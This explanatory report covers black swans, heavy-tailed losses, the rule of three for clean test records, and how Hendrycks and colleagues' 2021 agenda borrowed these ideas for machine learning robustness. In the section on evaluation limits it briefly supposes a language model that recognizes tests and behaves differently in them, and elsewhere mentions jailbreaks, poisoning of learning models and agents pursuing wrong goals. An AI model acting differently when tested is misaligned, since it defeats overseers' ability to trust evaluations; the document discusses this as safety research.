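# Black swans and heavy-tailed risk as reasons for making machine learning robust to rare events

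## What do "black swan", "heavy tail" and "long tail" mean?

A black swan is a high-impact event that those affected did not expect and that people explain away afterwards. A heavy-tailed distribution is a pattern of outcomes in which a few extreme values can outweigh all the rest combined. Both ideas belong to the study of risk, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader turned professor of risk engineering, did much to popularize them. Some machine learning safety researchers have since used them, most visibly in a 2021 research agenda, to argue that models should keep working in rare and extreme situations.

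The word "tail" is ambiguous in that argument. It can refer to the size of losses, to rare kinds of situations, or to events that nobody foresaw, and writers on machine learning may use it in any of these senses without specifying which.

### Black swans, white swans and grey ones

The term "black swan" comes from the Old World belief that all swans were white. A single sighting of a black swan in Australia disproved this belief, which rested on millions of sightings of white ones. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event with three properties: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and people concoct explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. Taleb's examples include the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet,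 so a black swan may be welcome, although writers on safety care about the harmful ones.

The best-known illustration of a black swan is the turkey in Taleb's essay *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008). Someone feeds the turkey for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, so the evidence is strongest on the evening of day 1,000. The next day, the turkey is killed. Its arithmetic was correct, but its record of meals contained no sign of the killing, and a longer record of the same kind would only have made it more confident.

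Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, and later users of the idea drop this part most often. The turkey's slaughter was a black swan for the turkey but, as Taleb (2020) puts it in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a white swan for the butcher, who knew the date. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were likewise a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. Taleb regards the search for an "objective" black swan, the same for every observer, as the worst misreading of his work. A failure of a machine learning system may therefore have been a black swan for the company that ran the system but not for an outside engineer, or for both of them in one year and neither in the next.

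Usage in AI safety is looser. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that an AI system is safe, defines a black swan as "a rare but catastrophic failure", without requiring that it be a surprise. One of its examples, which is therefore a failure already foreseen, is a user who finds a jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's safeguards) and obtains information about bioweapons. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, still take the observer into account. They call the standard view, which attributes black swans to an unpredictable and changing environment, incomplete because rare and very harmful events can also arise in an unchanging environment when people misperceive how likely or how bad they are. The turkey fits this account rather well, since a farm may follow the same routine every year.

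A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event that people know to be possible. Taleb counts such an event as a grey swan if it is consistent with the statistical properties of the data. His example is the pound's sudden move when the Brexit referendum result came out. The result was unexpected, but the size of the move was consistent with a power law (a kind of distribution explained in the next part) fitted to the pound's ordinary movements. For an analyst using a thin-tailed model, the same move would have been a black swan.

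Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, use "gray swan" for extreme events that are plausible but have never been observed, and they present a method for simulating them. They made small changes to the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, in a weather model until the simulated storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before striking the US East Coast. The altered Fiona reached a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. No such storm is on record, but known physics and slightly different starting conditions are enough to produce one.

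### Thin and heavy tails

Whether an event is a surprise depends on what people know, while how large it can be compared with ordinary events depends on the distribution. Taleb insists on this distinction, writing that black swans are not about fat tails and that "it is just that fat tails make them worse."

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the middle, where the extreme values lie. Taleb's standard example contrasts body weight, which is thin-tailed, with wealth, which is heavy-tailed. If someone who weighs 600 kilograms joins a thousand people who weigh 70 kilograms each, the group's total weight rises by less than 1 per cent. If someone who owns 100 billion dollars joins a thousand people who own 100,000 dollars each, the group's total wealth becomes about a thousand times larger.

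The survival function makes the difference exact. It gives, for every value x, the probability that a random quantity X exceeds x. If the tail is exponential, each further step of fixed length cuts that probability by the same factor. The tail of the normal distribution (the bell curve) shrinks faster still. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and in a power law it follows, for large x, the rule

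$$P(X > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

where C is a constant and α, the tail index, sets how fast the tail shrinks. (Strictly, C may itself vary with x, provided it does so ever more slowly.) Doubling x divides the probability by 2 to the power α, and it does so wherever one starts. With α = 2, each doubling leaves a quarter. The table sets Taleb's figures for the normal distribution beside his example of a power law for wealth.

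| Threshold | Normal, starting at 2 standard deviations | Power law with α = 2, starting at 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 44 | 1 in 62.5 |
| Twice as high | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 250 |
| Four times as high | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Eight times as high | 1 in 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 1 in 4,000 |

The two columns are close at the starting point. After two doublings, the event is practically impossible under the normal distribution but still occurs once in a thousand draws under the power law.

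The lower the tail index α, the more the extremes matter, and small changes in α can have large effects. Taleb reports that in publishing, moving α from 2.3 to 2 triples the sales of books that sell more than a million copies. At α = 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation is no longer meaningful. At α = 1 or below, the mean is also infinite, and the average of the observations never converges, however many one collects. Some heavy tails are not power laws. The tail of the lognormal distribution, for instance, shrinks more slowly than an exponential, but the distribution has a finite mean and variance.

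Heavy tails change where a large total comes from. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if two people together own 36 million dollars, the most likely split is closer to 35,999,000 and 1,000. Under a normal distribution, two independent deviations of three standard deviations are about 1,800 times as probable as a single deviation of six. The opposite holds for the main class of heavy-tailed distributions, which mathematicians call subexponential. If S is the sum of several independent draws from such a distribution and M is the largest of them, the ratio of P(S > x) to P(M > x) approaches 1 as x grows, so a very large total almost always comes from one very large draw. A ruinous total loss therefore tends to come from a single event.

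Extreme events in a heavy tail also have no typical size. Taleb contrasts this with human lifespan, which is thin-tailed. A woman of 79 in a developed country can expect to live about ten more years, and this falls to 4.7 years by age 90. For a pure power law with α above 1, the average of all values beyond a threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, which is double the threshold when α = 2. Taleb guesses that wars follow a similar pattern, so a war that kills more than 5 million people should kill around 10 million, and one that kills more than 500 million should kill a billion or more.

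Heavy-tailed quantities are calm most of the time. A normal distribution puts 68 per cent of observations within one standard deviation of the mean, while in financial markets, where tails are heavy, Taleb puts the share at between 75 and 95 per cent. The upheaval is concentrated in very few days. In one portfolio exposed to British interest rates, close to 99 per cent of the variation between 1988 and 2008 occurred on the day the European Monetary System collapsed. Heavy tails therefore produce long quiet records like the one that misled the turkey.

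Some harms are heavy-tailed because one piece of damage causes the next. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a section of an AI safety textbook, illustrates this by comparing shark attacks with forest fires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so the total toll depends on all the attacks together. A fire spreads from tree to neighbouring tree, so the few worst fires may account for most of the forest that burns. The textbook calls forest fires "long-tailed", while this report calls them "heavy-tailed". Taleb avoids both "heavy" and "long" because he considers them ambiguous, and engineers who work on self-driving cars use both words in a different sense, explained below.

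### Training, testing and distribution shift

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little so that the model makes fewer errors on a collection of examples called the training set. The developers then score the model on examples they kept out of training, called the test set.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of this sort from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. It contains 4,021 20-second clips of real driving, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation (comparing versions of a model during development) and 1,505 for testing. In a test clip, the model receives 12 seconds of driving, with the remaining 8 hidden, and has to propose a path for the car. The score depends on how close that path is to paths that human experts rated from 0 to 10.

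A test score is evidence about later driving only to the extent that later driving resembles the test. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives afterwards, and an input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution. Xu and colleagues deliberately built in some shift by including certain cities only in the test set. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, gives a simpler example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. If engineers collect driving data only on sunny days, rain is out-of-distribution, and the car may well struggle in it. If they then add rainy days, a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped may fall between the two sets of data, and a frozen road is far outside both.

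What counts as out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Heavy winter coats are ordinary objects, but they are new to a model trained only on data collected in summer. An input can also be missing because the sample was too small, even if nothing in the world has changed. Koopman uses the example of the American lottery Powerball, in which a ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning the grand prize. Someone who studied a million tickets would almost certainly never see a grand prize. Heavy tails make the necessary sample far larger.

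Robustness is a model's ability to keep working under such changes. A model is robust only in particular respects, as recent work on weather forecasting shows. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI weather models on tropical cyclones, which occupy only about 0.5 per cent of grid points in global climate simulations. One of the models, FGN, predicted the storm's position better than the leading European physics-based forecast for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they scored. It was less robust in predicting wind speed and tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The results suggest that FGN's early training caused this bias. It first learned from a reconstruction of past weather that understates cyclone winds, and further training on other data did not remove the bias.

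Taleb uses "robustness" differently. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, he recommends robustness to errors over better prediction, by which he means arranging one's affairs so that a wrong forecast does little damage. A bank with large reserves is robust in this sense even if its forecasting model is poor. People who argue for training models to withstand black swans take the idea of such events from Taleb, but they usually mean robustness in the machine learning sense.

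### One robotaxi, three kinds of tail

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. The software that drives these cars can illustrate every sense of "tail".

The long tail of inputs consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Most driving is uneventful, but the exceptions vary widely, and include an animal in the lane, a piece of furniture or an unusual vehicle. Xu and colleagues used automatic rules to search 6.4 million miles of driving logs for such scenes. The rules picked out about 0.1 per cent of the miles, and human reviewers rejected most of those, leaving 0.03 per cent.

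Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows why the number of kinds of surprise matters. Suppose a car runs into a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car fails just as often, but the same testing would reveal only 1 per cent of the kinds. Koopman calls the second case a "heavy tail". His example counts every surprise equally, so the term refers to the number of kinds and implies nothing about unequal losses.

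The blackout shows a mechanism that could make robotaxi losses heavy-tailed, though one bad Saturday cannot establish that they follow a power law. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Occasionally a car asks a human to confirm its choice, which causes little delay on an ordinary day. During the blackout the requests arrived together, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis even blocked others, and that such gridlock may be hard to undo for a company that treats each vehicle as independent. Delays led to more delays, much as a fire spreads through a forest.

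The Waymo incident was probably not a black swan. Waymo had a procedure for dark traffic lights and had used it successfully in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) said that broken traffic lights should be routine for a self-driving car. The company seems to have underestimated how many requests its present fleet would send at once, since it wrote afterwards that it was adapting a procedure from its early days to its current scale. The number of requests may have surprised the people in charge, and it was easy to explain the following week, which is Taleb's third mark of a black swan. But people know that a citywide power cut is possible, and the harm was congestion rather than catastrophe, so the incident was at most a grey swan.

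The blackout involved all three senses, but each can occur alone. Rare inputs, for example, need not be dangerous or surprising. The dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) includes accidents and road closures, but it also counts as long-tail anything outside the most common 80 per cent of an older driving dataset. Night driving, overtaking and changing lanes all qualify under this rule.

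Losses can be very unequal even when the input is ordinary and the failure is foreseeable. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis stuck in place after an earthquake or a flood. Any engineer can anticipate that a car might lose its connection and stop, and its cameras may show an ordinary street when it does. One stopped car is a nuisance, but several hundred at once on the roads that ambulances need are a disaster.

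A failure that nobody thought of, called an unknown unknown, can involve common objects and do no harm. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system, the part of a self-driving car that detects objects, and found that it had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear yellow raincoats and safety vests. No one involved had thought of this fault before the test.

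## Why are average scores and clean records weak evidence against rare disasters?

A model that passes all of its 10,000 tests may still be dangerous. It may fail too rarely for a failure to show up in the tests, or a few of its failures may do far more harm than all the others together. Either problem can occur without the other, so each needs its own mathematics.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

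Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p at every use, independently of all other uses. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

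$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). The 99 per cent bound is about 4.6/n.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore leave room for a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures for language models by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. By the same calculation, the clean record is compatible with up to about 300,000 failures over a billion uses, though the true number may be zero. A system with a lower failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would be expected to fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses. A tester would need three billion clean tests to bring the bound down to one expected failure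 in a billion uses.

High average scores can also hide rare failures. Success rates of 99.99 and 99.999 per cent look alike on most leaderboards, but over a billion uses the first means 100,000 failures and the second 10,000. The count also depends on what the tester regards as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* collected 9,000 answers from each model to the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 per cent of the time. Gemma produced almost none, but 14.1 per cent of its answers were classed as "non-refusal".

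Medicine has long used the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends asking how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule accounts only for the numbers, not for missed cases, so if a grader notices only half of a model's failures, the bound on the true rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The bound is also an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

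The bound depends heavily on the tests being independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the effective n is 100 and the bound rises to 3 per cent. The problem is worse if a language model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the results then all depend on one policy, which limits how much we can learn from any number of them.

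The rule also applies only if the failure rate stays the same. After 1,000 safe days, Taleb's turkey could have used it to calculate an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its daily risk of being killed. A risk that high would still mean a two-in-three chance of death within a year. But the rule did not apply, because the turkey's true risk was zero on most days and 100 per cent on one.

Kaur measures how strong a clean result is as evidence by calculating how much more probable it is under half a given harm rate than under the full rate. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, a clean run through all 520 is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it is only 1.3 times as probable. Even with 100,000 independent prompts,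 a clean result can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above roughly 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur does not conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. For harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Below about 1.3 in 1,000, one failure is stronger evidence than the clean run. Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones helps far more than making it longer. In a made-up example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attack by this team is as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts testing for a one-in-a-thousand harm.

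### Unequal losses

All these calculations count failures, which is enough if every failure does about the same harm. If the harm varies, we also need to know how much each kind of failure contributes to the expected loss.

Let X be the size of a loss and f its probability density, and let K be the level that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds, so that P(X > K) = q = 0.0001. The share of the expected loss that lies beyond K is

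$$S = \frac{\int_K^\infty x f(x)\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x f(x)\,dx}$$

Take first an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, for which P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ. Then K = ln(1/q) ≈ 9.2. The denominator is 1, and integrating the numerator by parts gives

$$S = (K+1)e^{-K} = q\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{q}\right) \approx 0.001$$

The worst one in 10,000 losses thus accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the expected loss, and ignoring it does no great harm.

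Now take a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with minimum loss L and tail index α above 1. Here P(X > x) = (L/x)^α for every x above L, and the density is αL^α x^(−α−1). The numerator becomes

$$\int_K^\infty x f(x)\,dx = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$$

and setting K = L gives the mean, αL/(α − 1). Dividing one by the other leaves (L/K)^(α−1), and since q = (L/K)^α,

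$$S = q^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

With α = 1.16, the share is 0.0001 to the power 0.138, or about 28 per cent. This is called the "80/20" distribution because a fifth of the people may own four-fifths of the wealth, and the formula gives 80 per cent when q = 0.2.

| Distribution of losses | Mean, in multiples of the minimum | Share of expected loss beyond the one-in-10,000 level |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 11 | 43% |
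| Power law, α = 1.16 | 7.3 | 28% |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 6 | 22% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 3 | 4.6% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 2 | 1% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| Exponential | (minimum is zero) | 0.1% |

By this measure, a power law with α = 3 is close to the exponential. Rare events dominate the expected loss only when α is fairly close to 1, so a heavy tail alone is not enough.

When losses are heavy-tailed, an average of past losses is likely to be too low. A record of 10,000 losses has a 37 per cent chance of containing none beyond the one-in-10,000 level. If the largest 20 per cent of losses make up 80 per cent of the total, losses beyond that level account for 28 per cent of the expected loss. Taleb reports that in a distribution of this kind, 92 per cent of observations fall below the true mean. The worst loss on record is also an unreliable guide to how large future losses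 can be. Taleb gives the example of an engineer who builds a levee to withstand the highest flood so far. That flood was higher than every earlier one, so a levee built by the same method a year before it would have been too low.

### How much data, and how good an estimate

An average stabilizes as observations accumulate, but it does so slowly under heavy tails because it depends on values that seldom occur. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations are needed to make an average as stable as that of 30 observations from a normal distribution. With a tail index of 3, it took 120 observations from a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped with a power-law tail on each side, and 543 from a Pareto distribution. For an 80/20 distribution, which Taleb assigns a tail index of about 1.14, it took over a billion times more observations than for the normal.

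These figures come from a rough approximation and are probably too high. Applying the paper's definition to its tabulated values gives about 45 observations for the Student t and 60 for the Pareto. By the same definition, the 80/20 case would need roughly a million, which is far fewer than a billion but still an unacceptable number of serious accidents.

One can instead estimate α from the data and calculate the mean from α. Taleb considers this more reliable than a raw average because α also takes account of extremes that have not yet occurred. But the mean, αL/(α − 1), changes very quickly when α is near 1. It is 11 times the minimum, L, at α = 1.1 and only 6 times at α = 1.2. Suppose the true α is 1.15 and an analyst has 1,000 recorded losses. The standard error of the usual estimate is α/√n, or about 0.036, so a typical 95 per cent interval runs from 1.08 to 1.22. Across that narrow interval,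 the mean ranges from 5.5 to nearly 14 times the minimum.

This calculation assumes that the losses follow a Pareto distribution, but real data are messier. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb reports more than 40,000 estimates of α from different samples of economic data, with an average error above 1. An error smaller than that was enough to multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. Researchers have applied extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, to language models. It offers more careful ways to extrapolate, but it also requires an estimate of how heavy the tail is.

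Also, no run of small losses can rule out a heavy tail, although one enormous loss can rule out a thin one. The collapse of Argentina's stock market on 12 August 2019 showed in a single day that the market's tail was heavier than earlier data had suggested. Taleb notes that it would take a very long time to learn that a tail was thinner than previously thought.

### Yes/no outcomes and the four quadrants

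The rule of three needs no assumption about the size of losses, because each trial either fails or succeeds. If a tester records 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, a single trial can change the average of n trials by at most 1/n. The standard error of the failure rate is at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 tests. When losses are unbounded, there is no such limit on the error of the average loss, because the next loss may be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

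Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that researchers often confuse yes/no forecasts with real-world payoffs. The paper describes a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up, but has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent because a fall is unlikely but may be very large. Taleb also compares a yes/no forecast of a "disaster" to health insurance that pays one fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

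Yes/no questions are also less sensitive to errors in the model. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds ten times the minimum is 7.9 per cent if α is 1.1 and 6.3 per cent if α is 1.2. An analyst who is unsure which value is right can still say that such losses are uncommon, but the average loss is nearly twice as large if α is 1.1 as if it is 1.2.

Taleb combines the type of outcome with the type of tail to form four quadrants:

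| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Only yes or no matters** | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: statistics is still usable |
| **The size matters** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: statistical estimates are unsafe |

The number of people a war kills belongs in the fourth quadrant. A bet on a football match belongs in the top row, and so does a test that marks each answer right or wrong. But the harm from a wrong answer can vary in size, and if such harms are heavy-tailed, which is an empirical question, a good estimate of the error rate is little help in estimating the expected harm. When nobody knows the distribution, Taleb treats it as heavy-tailed as a precaution. For the fourth quadrant, he advises either not relying on statistical estimates or limiting the possible loss, which moves the decision into the third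 quadrant.

### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, thinks this is too pessimistic about prediction. If a single power law describes earthquakes of every size, a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop, and nothing distinguishes the two in advance. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argues that some extremes are different. These "dragon kings" are even larger than the power law for smaller events would suggest, because an additional, typically self-reinforcing, mechanism has amplified them. Paris, for instance, is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralized government. *Prediction* (2010) presents the concept as a direct refutation of the claim that black swans characterize most systems.

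The main evidence comes from stock markets. The Nasdaq index falls by 10 per cent in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would occur about once in 4 million years, yet many crashes of that size have happened in recent decades. Sornette concludes that daily losses become dependent during a crash, so daily figures understate the danger. Sornette and a colleague therefore measured whole runs of losses in the index over 20 years. One distribution, with a tail slightly heavier than an exponential, fitted about 99 per cent of the runs. The few others, including the crashes of October 1987 and April 2000, were so large that the researchers rejected, at the 99.9 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that they came from the same distribution as the rest.

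A disaster caused by a distinct mechanism may give a warning. Carbon-composite pressure tanks for rockets emit sound as small cracks form under stress, and the emissions accelerate in a characteristic pattern before the tank bursts. Sornette reported in 2009 that the European aerospace industry routinely used this pattern to predict failure. More generally, Sornette writes in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, and its fluctuations grow. Such signs indicate that a change is close, but not exactly when it will come. They also differ between systems. Sornette notes in the same essay that great financial crashes often follow a period of stable or even falling volatility.

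It is uncertain how far this extends. Some seismologists see an excess of very large earthquakes on particular faults, while others find that it disappears once they stop dividing the data by fault. Sornette lists successful warnings, including one before the American housing market peaked in 2006, but doesn't say how many false alarms there were, so the method is hard to judge. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since Sornette uses "black swan" for an extreme event from a power law, which Taleb would call a grey swan. Dragon kings are evidence that some extremes have detectable causes, but they don't show what to do about an event that nobody has thought to monitor. They also make extrapolation harder, since a power law fitted to smaller events will underestimate them.

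Even detecting a cause does little good if the people in charge ignore it. Sornette and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 disasters and found that organizations had suppressed warnings. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to the O-rings that sealed its booster rockets increased sharply in the cold. Managers still went ahead with the launch when the temperature was 2 °C.

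## How did these ideas enter machine learning safety, and what do the agendas argue?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest borrowing from Taleb in machine learning safety, a short passage headed "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". Four researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI wrote the paper to show their colleagues which safety problems were ready to work on. They chose robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving models the right goals) and systemic safety (protecting the wider setting in which a model runs, for instance from cyberattacks). Under robustness, they ask for models that withstand attackers, unusual situations and black swans, including "once-in-a-century events".

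### The argument of the 2021 agenda

Hendrycks and colleagues do not number their premises, and they mix them with examples. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

1. Rare events can do enormous harm.
2. Current models often fail in unusual situations, and more data has not been enough to fix this.
3. Future systems will work in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops, which will produce more extreme events than those seen today.
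4. Matching human robustness will not be enough, because groups of people also cope badly with such events.
5. Developers have reasons to make systems partly robust, but few reasons to prepare for events outside past experience, even though black swans are inevitable.

Machine learning systems must be unusually robust to avoid failing in settings where rare events dominate. This argument for robustness assumes that more robust models would prevent much of the harm, which is a separate question.

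The main example for the first premise is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, each reaction set off others, and a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that computer systems can both create extreme events and succumb to them. The chain of reactions illustrates how losses become heavy-tailed. The crash is a less obvious example of a model receiving a strange input, because much of each system's input was the behaviour of the others.

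The second premise draws on self-driving cars, where the long tail consists of unusual inputs. A car must recognize a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, but ignore one that is on a shirt, on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. Any of these mistakes could kill someone, but a missed stop sign normally causes one crash, and the damage does not spread as it did in the stock market. Hendrycks and colleagues use "long tail events" for both cases, so evidence that odd inputs are common can look like evidence that a few events dominate the total harm.

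They add that models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still could not handle unusual road scenes. This was a fair description in 2021, but it is less accurate now. By December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis could cross thousands of dark traffic signals in a day, although the company still ran into trouble during a citywide blackout. That progress weakens the premise for driving but does not refute it, because it does not show that data alone was enough.

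The third premise is a forecast. Its mechanism is plausible and also makes forest fires heavy-tailed, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer no measurements of how much more connected or extreme the future will be. They support the fourth premise with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which showed how badly even groups of people handle rare, high-impact events.

Their best evidence for the fifth premise comes from aviation. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to keep up with a competitor, took shortcuts on safety and pressured inspectors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Strict regulation usually comes only after such a disaster, so it can prevent a repeat but not the first one. The case shows that competition can lead a company to neglect safety, but it is only indirect evidence about events that nobody has experienced, because unsafe design is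 a familiar hazard in aviation.

### The research it asks for

The agenda first proposes that researchers build harsher benchmarks, which would find a system's breaking point using extreme distribution shifts that are difficult even for people. Researchers should prefer "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones. Where real examples are too scarce, simulated data could reproduce the structure of real extreme events.

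Most robustness tests in 2021 asked a model to classify something, usually a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to study competent errors, their term for cases where a system skilfully carries out the wrong routine. For example, a digital assistant might know how to book a flight with a credit card but choose the wrong destination. To study such failures, researchers could build interactive environments and subject them to random shocks, each of a different kind, that permanently change how the environment develops. In other environments, a system's own outputs would change the conditions it faces next, as happened in the Flash Crash.

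The agenda also calls for unusual training data. The performance of many models depended largely on the amount of data and the number of adjustable parameters, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest looking for rare but especially instructive examples, or altering and simulating data to produce scenes that would be hard to record naturally. They reason that experience of unusual situations makes a system more robust to later ones. Experiments are needed to show how far this carries over from one kind of surprise to another.

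Finally, models should be able to adapt quickly after release, because nobody can anticipate everything during training. An attacker could exploit this by feeding misleading data to a model that is still learning, so the agenda also calls for defences against such attacks. It suggests that work on rare accidents and work on deliberate attacks might merge. An attacker searches for the input on which a model does worst, so a model that performs well under attack may also handle rare events that arise by chance.

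Some of the protection has to come from monitoring. An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on, so that a person can step in or the system can switch to a safer mode. According to the agenda, detectors for large-scale images in 2021 could not reliably flag even previously unseen random noise as anomalous.

### The link to existential risk

The 2021 paper says little openly about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe). Dan Hendrycks, its first author, explained why in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research. The paper was for the whole machine learning community, and he hoped more than a third of that community would eventually work on safety. Many academics would have dismissed a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), so the paper avoids the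 term.

Hendrycks then connected reliability to safety, arguing that a system can hardly be safe unless it is highly reliable, and that reliability may not come automatically as models grow more capable. No classifier yet worked reliably on atypical inputs, even for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that models had long since mastered. An agent may also become unreliable in a novel or extreme situation and start skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. If the agent is powerful enough, one such failure could be an existential catastrophe. Other systems could deliberately exploit the same weaknesses, so Hendrycks regarded robustness to rare events as a simpler step toward robustness against attackers.

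The paper's argument is about whether a system can endure an event that is itself enormous, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis. The newsletter's argument only requires an unfamiliar situation, and the harm is large because the agent is powerful. It would therefore work even without heavy-tailed shocks, but the evidence for it is weaker. Results on MNIST show that high accuracy on ordinary inputs does not guarantee robustness, but a classifier that misreads distorted digits has no goals, so these results don't show that an agent would pursue the wrong ones.

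*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "long-tail risks" in yet another sense, which includes speculative, long-term dangers from AI, up to the end of humanity. One of these dangers is that people build systems more powerful than themselves. The 2021 agenda uses almost the same words for events such as a stop sign appearing on a shirt.

The Pragmatic AI Safety series, written for readers already concerned about existential risk, divides the subject differently. In its fifth post, Hendrycks and a co-author still describe robustness as the response to events that may be unforeseen, highly impactful or adversarial, but adversarial robustness is the only robustness problem with its own entry. They now place unexpected rare events and unknown unknowns under anomaly detection, which they rate as equally important and more neglected.

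The post relates the two approaches through a formula from risk analysis:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}$$

Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to rare events, while detection reduces its exposure to them. Suppose a self-driving car reaches a kind of ice that it has never encountered. A robust car would drive on safely. A car with a good detector would pull over, which works even if it can't drive on the ice, provided it detects the ice in time and has somewhere safe to stop.

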